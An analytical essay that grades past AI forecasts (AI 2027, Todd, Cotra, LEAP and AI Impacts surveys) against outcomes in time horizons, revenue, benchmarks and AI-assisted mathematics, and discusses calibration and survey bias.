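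The forecasters found that progress on time horizons ran at 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had published with the scenario, and at 1.04 times the pace in the model the graph was meant to show. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error.

Todd reports that a later grading put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the rise from the earlier grading may come from the authors dropping some old predictions, including inaccurate ones about benchmark scores for mid-2025. Revenue was far ahead of the scenario by then. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, while the scenario gave its leading company $38 billion in September 2026.

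A forecast that assumes accelerating growth can match the data for a year and then miss by a wide margin. The trajectory that matched METR's measurements in 2025 gets much steeper, reaching an 80% horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. If the horizon instead grows from Mythos's 3.1 hours in May and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 14 hours by then, roughly an eighth of the forecast.

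*AI 2027* was intended as its authors' most likely single story, and its events happen earlier than their median dates. When they graded it, Eli Lifland's median for the full automation of coding was the early 2030s and Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2029. They should therefore have expected reality to run somewhat behind the scenario, and the lag doesn't show that they were overconfident.

### Who was too slow and who was too fast

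According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent AI progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only company leaders were usually too optimistic, and he suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

That ranking covers 18 months of unusually fast progress, a period in which a group that always forecasts fast progress will look good. Such a group would have looked worse in 2016, when researchers were too optimistic about robots. Todd also scored his own forecasts and chose which forecasts to compare, but he is open about his errors, and most of the numbers he uses are public.

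Leaders' most prominent claims about AI have a poor record of coming true on time. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, listed five such forecasts as settled by September. One was right, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Four were wrong: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its results don't show how often leaders' forecasts are right in general.

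The correct forecast was about an exam, while three of the four wrong ones were about work. Naam similarly argues that the *AI 2027* scenario greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can do, although it roughly matched METR's tests. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

AI revenue has grown faster than superforecasters expected, which is evidence against the view that benchmark scores race ahead while usefulness lags. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had passed $100 billion by July. AI use at work was also higher than the panel had expected, with 5.7% of work tasks AI-assisted at the end of 2025, against a typical forecast of 4%. Customers don't pay that much for something useless, but they can pay for a tool that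 helps with a small part of many jobs, so revenue is weak evidence of whether AI can do a whole job. Todd's own revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

### Two ways to misread a trend

Todd traces his early misses to two mistakes, which he had corrected by the end of 2025.

He had thought of a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as small. In percentage points it is, but it doubles the odds of success, from 1 in 49 to 1 in 24. On the log-odds scale that several scaling studies use, it is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. The two ways of extending the same rise soon give very different forecasts:

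| Steps after the first score | Adding 2 points each time | Adding the same log-odds each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 26% |
| 5 | 12% | 42% |
| 6 | 14% | 60% |

The log-odds version also slows down near the top, which guards against forecasting 110% on a nearly saturated test. But progress can still depart from the extrapolated trend. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 24% to 41% during 2025. Continuing that gain in log-odds for nine more months gives about 55% in September 2026. The best score was 94%, so a forecaster who had avoided Todd's first mistake would still have been far too low.

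His other mistake was to average an old trend with a new one. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the two rates, but the faster rate continued.

Cotra used similar reasoning to forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. On 14 January it was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might be faster than that trend, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative and that she now expected more than 100 hours.

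A forecaster who can't tell which of two trends will hold can reasonably choose an estimate between them, since this limits the largest possible error, but the forecast's range should include both. At the faster rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, five hours becomes about 46 by the end of December, which is above Cotra's 80th percentile. She therefore gave less than a 20% chance to growth continuing at its recent speed.

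We may never know exactly how wrong she was, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours on the suite she was forecasting. The evidence she gave in March was less formal. Opus 4.6 had succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, and agents had completed certain very precisely specified programming projects that would take people weeks.

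In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research and development without people by the end of 2026. Colleagues told her this was a bit high, but in March she thought it was about right after all. Her estimate for the kind of software task in METR's suite had more than quadrupled, but her estimate for full automation, which also needs research judgement and creativity, had hardly changed.

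### From exam problems to open problems

Mathematics gives the clearest test so far of whether success on exams carries over to new work. FrontierMath problems are very hard but have known answers, whereas open problems don't and may need new methods. Good mathematicians have usually tried to solve open problems for years without success.

Most forecasters expected a long gap between AI solving difficult problems with known answers and solving unsolved ones. According to Todd, the median researcher in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey expected that in about 2054 AI would solve an unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems with a $1 million prize each. The LEAP panel considered a weaker condition, that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030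 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between difficult problems with known answers and new ideas.

A few people came closer. Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, predicted the progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In December 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that within a few years AI would work through the literature and solve thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile (*AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*). Even people who followed the subject closely had little warning. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt said models were at "about the level of a contest problem" (quoted in Alberto 2026, *The Month AI Conquered Math*).

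The results came within months:

- In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. A week later, human researchers used the core of its proof to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026).
- In September OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the flow of fluids, in 88 hours.
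- In October the company released solutions to 372 long-standing problems out of about 4,000 it had tried, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports.
- In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The communities behind the proof checker Lean certified the 17-million-line proof within a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

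The October release included 90 of the top 500 open problems on one list, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Hindustan Times describes the AI results as covering the whole of mathematics, from algebra and geometry to probability and logic.

The researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a Millennium problem was about 28 years too late. This was probably partly because they assumed that what is hard for people is also hard for AI. Millennium problems are the hardest tasks people can name, so it seemed natural that AI would solve them last. The same survey predicted that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, 12 years before they would solve a Millennium problem. AI solved the famous problems while agents were still failing at ordinary research projects.

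These results are strong evidence that skill carried over from exam problems to new ones. People who had treated FrontierMath as a test of exam technique underestimated what its scores implied. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI mostly used one prompt and that each solution took about three hours' worth of computing on average. That makes it less likely that people did the hard part themselves when preparing each problem.

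It is less clear how far this evidence applies beyond mathematics. Programs can check a finished proof, and people had written a precise statement of each of these problems. OpenAI solved about 9% of the problems it tried and has not released data on the others, so outsiders cannot tell which kinds of problem its models still fail to solve. The Riemann proof was also joint work. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, after which Claude made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Choosing an approach is closer to open-ended work than carrying it out is.

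After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, signed a letter warning that AI companies might close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. AI's solutions can also open lines of research, as when researchers reused the Erdős proof within a week. A count of solved problems doesn't measure either effect.

### Whether the ranges were wide enough

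A median can be close by luck and a good forecaster can miss, so calibration depends on the ranges. Few forecasters published any, and even fewer of those ranges have clear outcomes:

| Forecast | Middle estimate | Range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2021, MATH score in June 2022 | 13% | above 20% "extremely unlikely" | 50%, far outside |
| Steinhardt in 2022, MATH and MMLU scores in July 2023 | not reported | full distribution | 41st and 66th percentiles, inside |
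| Cotra in January 2026, 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | 15 to 40 hours (20th to 80th percentile) | she moved to over 100 hours by March |
| Todd, 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 6 hours | about 5 to 9 hours | 3.1 hours by May, not yet settled |

Todd also reports that three of his forecasts fell within his ranges and two missed because they predicted much slower progress than occurred. He does not say what probability the ranges were meant to contain. If it was 80%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer out of five within range about 26% of the time, so this result is no evidence that he was poorly calibrated. It is a little more informative that both misses underestimated progress.

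The AI Digest survey published its 421 respondents' median forecasts for benchmarks, and a median can be accurate even when the individual forecasts are badly calibrated. Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) / 3 ≈ 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But if the three events were independent, the forecasts implied a 12% chance that all three would happen, so the result was unlikely but not remarkable. The question about a fourth category, persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI removed that category.

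The LEAP forecasts on Millennium problems look worse. The panel gave a 10% chance by 2027, for a squared error of 0.81. One miss proves little, but the panel's forecasts were also too low for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and revenue, a pattern that is harder to attribute to bad luck.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that, across all its questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. A single expert's range is therefore too narrow, even if that expert is as uncertain as the average one. If the forecasts roughly follow bell curves, it is only about 70% as wide as a range that combines all the experts' forecasts.

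A larger problem with the surveys of researchers is that wording can change the answer by decades. In the 2024 round, the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the median date for AI being able to automate every occupation was 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers do not know why the gap is so large. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so at least one of these dates must be badly wrong, and nobody will know which until much later.

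Wide ranges have a drawback too. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers as a group gave a 10% chance of such machines by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Almost any outcome over the next few years would fit that forecast, so although it is probably honest, it is of little use to an employer or a regulator.

### Who answered, and which questions

Respondents to these surveys are not a random sample. AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter. About three quarters of its respondents said they had worked or studied in AI, and most of those had five years' experience or less. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and got a 10% response rate. Portfolio adds that it probably under-represents staff at the leading companies, who publish less at the conferences from which it took its list. *Artificial General Intelligence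 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a bias in the other direction, since people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

The record also contains few independent outcomes. Forecasts for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons and open problems were all too low, largely because companies found that they could train models to reason on verifiable tasks. Counting these as four independent errors would overstate how badly forecasters do in general and how likely the next forecast is to be too low. A forecaster who doubles every estimate to correct for 2025 and 2026 is assuming that another advance of the same size is coming.

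Organisers mainly ask about things they can score, which matters most for forecasting rapid generalisation. Superforecasters noticed this about ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with a group of superforecasters from 2024. The median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expects AI to win by 2028, earlier than the experts do. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that many of the same people thought a win would mean little. Many of the questions concern weather, sport and finance, where AI has better access to data. Organisers also test several systems every two weeks, so one may eventually win by chance.

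One of the LEAP panel's questions is almost directly about rapid generalisation. It describes a world in 2030 where AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days, outperforms any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP* gives the average expert's probability for this as 23%, against 28% for a slow scenario in which AI remains a useful assistant. A critic replied that the post's summary probably misreports what the experts were asked. The rapid scenario also combines several abilities that need not arrive together. By the end of 2026 AI had arguably gone further in mathematics than the scenario describes for research, but nobody had shown comparable progress in writing novels or developing cures.
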